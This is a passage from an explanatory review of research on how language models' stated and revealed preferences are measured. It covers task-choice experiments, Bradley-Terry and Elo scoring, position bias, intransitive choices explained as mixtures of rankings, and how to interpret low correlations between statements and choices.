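This is good evidence that the prompt doesn't reliably raise the correlation, but not that models ignored the prompt. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might not reproduce its stated ranking, because the scoring gives a win to every value that supports the chosen action. If creativity were ranked last but usually supported the same action as truthfulness, which was ranked first, creativity would win most of its dilemmas and get a high rating. The prompt also turned the stated answers into a strict ranking of 16 values, including values the model might have called equal.

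### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model that decides what a fictional AI system should do has nothing at stake in the answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models from ten companies carry out the tasks they picked. The model named its choice on the first line of its response and then started work. There were three experiments:

- *Tedium.* The model chose between a shorter and a longer version of one task, such as sorting 40 or 80 words alphabetically. Three kinds of task were tedious and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors.
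- *Questions.* The model chose which of two questions to answer, from 200 questions in ten categories. Most came from the website Quora.
- *Jobs.* The model chose between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. The researchers cut off its work after 300 tokens to save money, but the model did not know this when it chose.

They scored the choices in the last two experiments with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score β and allows for a preference for the first position, α:

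P(first option) = σ(β of first − β of second + α)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. The researchers converted the scores to the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen and a 600-point lead means a 97% chance.

Correcting for position was essential. On the job tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks 99.6% of the time. It would still pick the first 89% of the time if the second were 600 points better. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the position effect was only 16 points.

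Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of the same output length, and this difference grew with capability. Comparing the two kinds of task helps discriminant validity, because a model that merely liked short answers would treat both alike. Among the questions, nearly all models most liked the "leisure" ones, which a language model had written to elicit the sort of essays that models produce when free to write anything. People wrote the other questions, so models may have responded to the writing as well as to the subject.

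The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 for the ten question categories and 0.63 for individual questions. It was 0.53 for the nine job sectors and 0.46 for individual jobs. Averaging over a category or sector reduces noise, which probably explains part of why those correlations are higher. Very noisy scores could not correlate at 0.79 under the attenuation formula, so the category scores must be fairly reliable for most models.

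### Does doing the task make a choice consequential?

Wang and colleagues argue that Gu and colleagues did not measure revealed preferences, because the scenarios they used were hypothetical. The same objection applies to the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*. Wang and colleagues compare their design to incentive-compatible experiments in economics, in which people benefit most by choosing what they really prefer.

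The comparison between people and models is only partly convincing. A person who agrees to sort 160 words instead of 80 loses time and gets bored, and economists have evidence from outside the experiment that people care about both. Nobody has comparable evidence for models. If researchers infer from a model's choices that it dislikes sorting, they cannot use this dislike to prove that the choices had a downside for the model.

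One way to get independent evidence is to use a preferred outcome as a reward. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when success brings about an outcome they rank highly. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect, according to Wang and colleagues. This suggests that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones at the top, though a reward might fail for other reasons, such as the model already doing its best.

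Having the model do the task it chooses is still useful, even if the model has nothing at stake. An agent that picks jobs from a queue also names a task and then does it, so the choices are a sample of the behaviour a company would want to predict. But Wang and colleagues had no condition in which models only stated which task they would prefer, so their results cannot show whether having to do the work changes the choice. Running the same pairs of tasks without the work would test this with little compute.

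A later study, *Social Priors* (2026), reuses the design but presents every pair in both orders, varies who benefits from the work, and lets the model opt out. The opt-out matters because a forced choice between two tasks shows which one the model favours, but not whether it would rather do neither.

### Choices that no single ranking explains

All the rankings so far assume that a model has one order of preference, which noise may obscure. Circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, cast doubt on this assumption. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models on four tasks. Given two items, the models judged which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which city was larger, or which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models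 compared every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and with the items in both orders.

Noise alone can produce an occasional cycle. If every item has one score and is affected by independent noise of the same kind, though, the choice probabilities must still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if A beats B in 60% of runs and B beats C in 70%, A must beat C in at least 70%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b clearly violated this condition. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

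In nearly all combinations of model and task, such violations were larger than noise around a single ranking could explain. They remained within each wording and order of the prompt, so differences in wording and order cannot fully explain them.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose it uses the order A, B, C in a third of runs, B, C, A in another third and C, A, B in the rest. A then beats B in two thirds of runs, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds. The combined results form a cycle even though the ranking in each run is consistent. Voting theorists have known for centuries that the same effect can occur when voters' rankings are combined.

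To look for such mixtures, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model. Each ranking k has a weight π, its own scores β and a probability α of choosing by coin flip:

P(A over B) = sum over k of π × (α/2 + (1 − α) × σ(β of A − β of B))

They allowed up to five rankings and calculated the effective number of rankings from their weights. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Asterisks in the table mark estimates for which the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

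| | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

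The researchers then hid all the comparisons for some pairs of items and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking. Its advantage was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations. The table also shows several rankings for most models on those last two tasks, so a high number of rankings is weak evidence unless prediction also improves. Values near 5 are also doubtful because five was the maximum allowed, and the method was less accurate on simulated data that really had five rankings.

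Multiple rankings also don't necessarily reflect multiple sets of values. City populations have a correct order, but DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They interpret the results on moral dilemmas as competing values, but acknowledge that they have not validated the rankings independently and that correlated noise could produce similar patterns. The main fits also pool all the wordings, so some rankings might be specific to particular prompts, which would make them a kind of if-then profile.

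### What happens to the true score

A true score is an average over repetitions, so a model that switches between several rankings still has a true score, but that score may not describe any of its behaviour. If a model ranks honesty first of five values in 60% of runs and last in 40%, its average rank is 2.6. More runs would make the estimate of this average more precise, but the model never ranks honesty second or third. Reporting each ranking and how often it occurs would describe the model better.

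Chawla and colleagues' study presented each comparison in a separate prompt, so the results don't show whether a model would keep the same ranking throughout a conversation. If it did, its statements and choices would agree within one conversation and often disagree across two, even without priming by earlier questions.

Some of the variety may come from the persona that a model adopts. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that predicted which tasks a model would choose in its default persona. Strengthening or weakening that pattern also shifted the choices of every other persona tested. Different personas may therefore rank tasks differently while relying partly on the same internal signal of what is worth choosing.

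### What a low correlation can show

A low correlation between statements and choices means that stated scores collected in that way predict those choices poorly, which is reason enough not to use them for that purpose. But it does not show that the model misrepresents itself, or that its choices reflect its real preferences and its statements don't.

A model's overall ranking can reverse completely between abstract questions and scenarios because of a modest change in how often it uses each of two underlying rankings. Suppose these two rankings are exact opposites, and the model uses the first in 60% of runs with abstract questions and 40% of runs with scenarios. The overall rankings from the two settings then correlate at −1, although the model has the same two underlying rankings in both and the frequency of each has changed by only 20 percentage points.

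Mistakes in carrying out a preference can also lower the correlation. A model that values privacy but misjudges which action protects it will appear not to value privacy. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that estimating preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than estimating preferences alone.

To narrow down the explanations, a researcher needs to know how reliable both rankings are. Mahajan and colleagues note that their rankings were stable across identical runs, but at temperature 0 this is little evidence that the rankings would hold under other wordings. They could compare rankings from different sets of questions and from different halves of the dilemmas, then use the results to correct the correlation between the two rankings for attenuation.

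A correlation near zero is hardest to interpret when most answers are neutral. A model that answers "it depends" about privacy and security in general, and again in a particular dilemma, has been consistent, but a ranking that discards neutral answers leaves this consistency out. Forcing a choice in the dilemmas is still reasonable if the model will have to act in real use, because it will then have to choose even when the options are nearly tied. The forced choice shows what the model would do, and the rate of neutral answers suggests how easily a different wording might change that choice.
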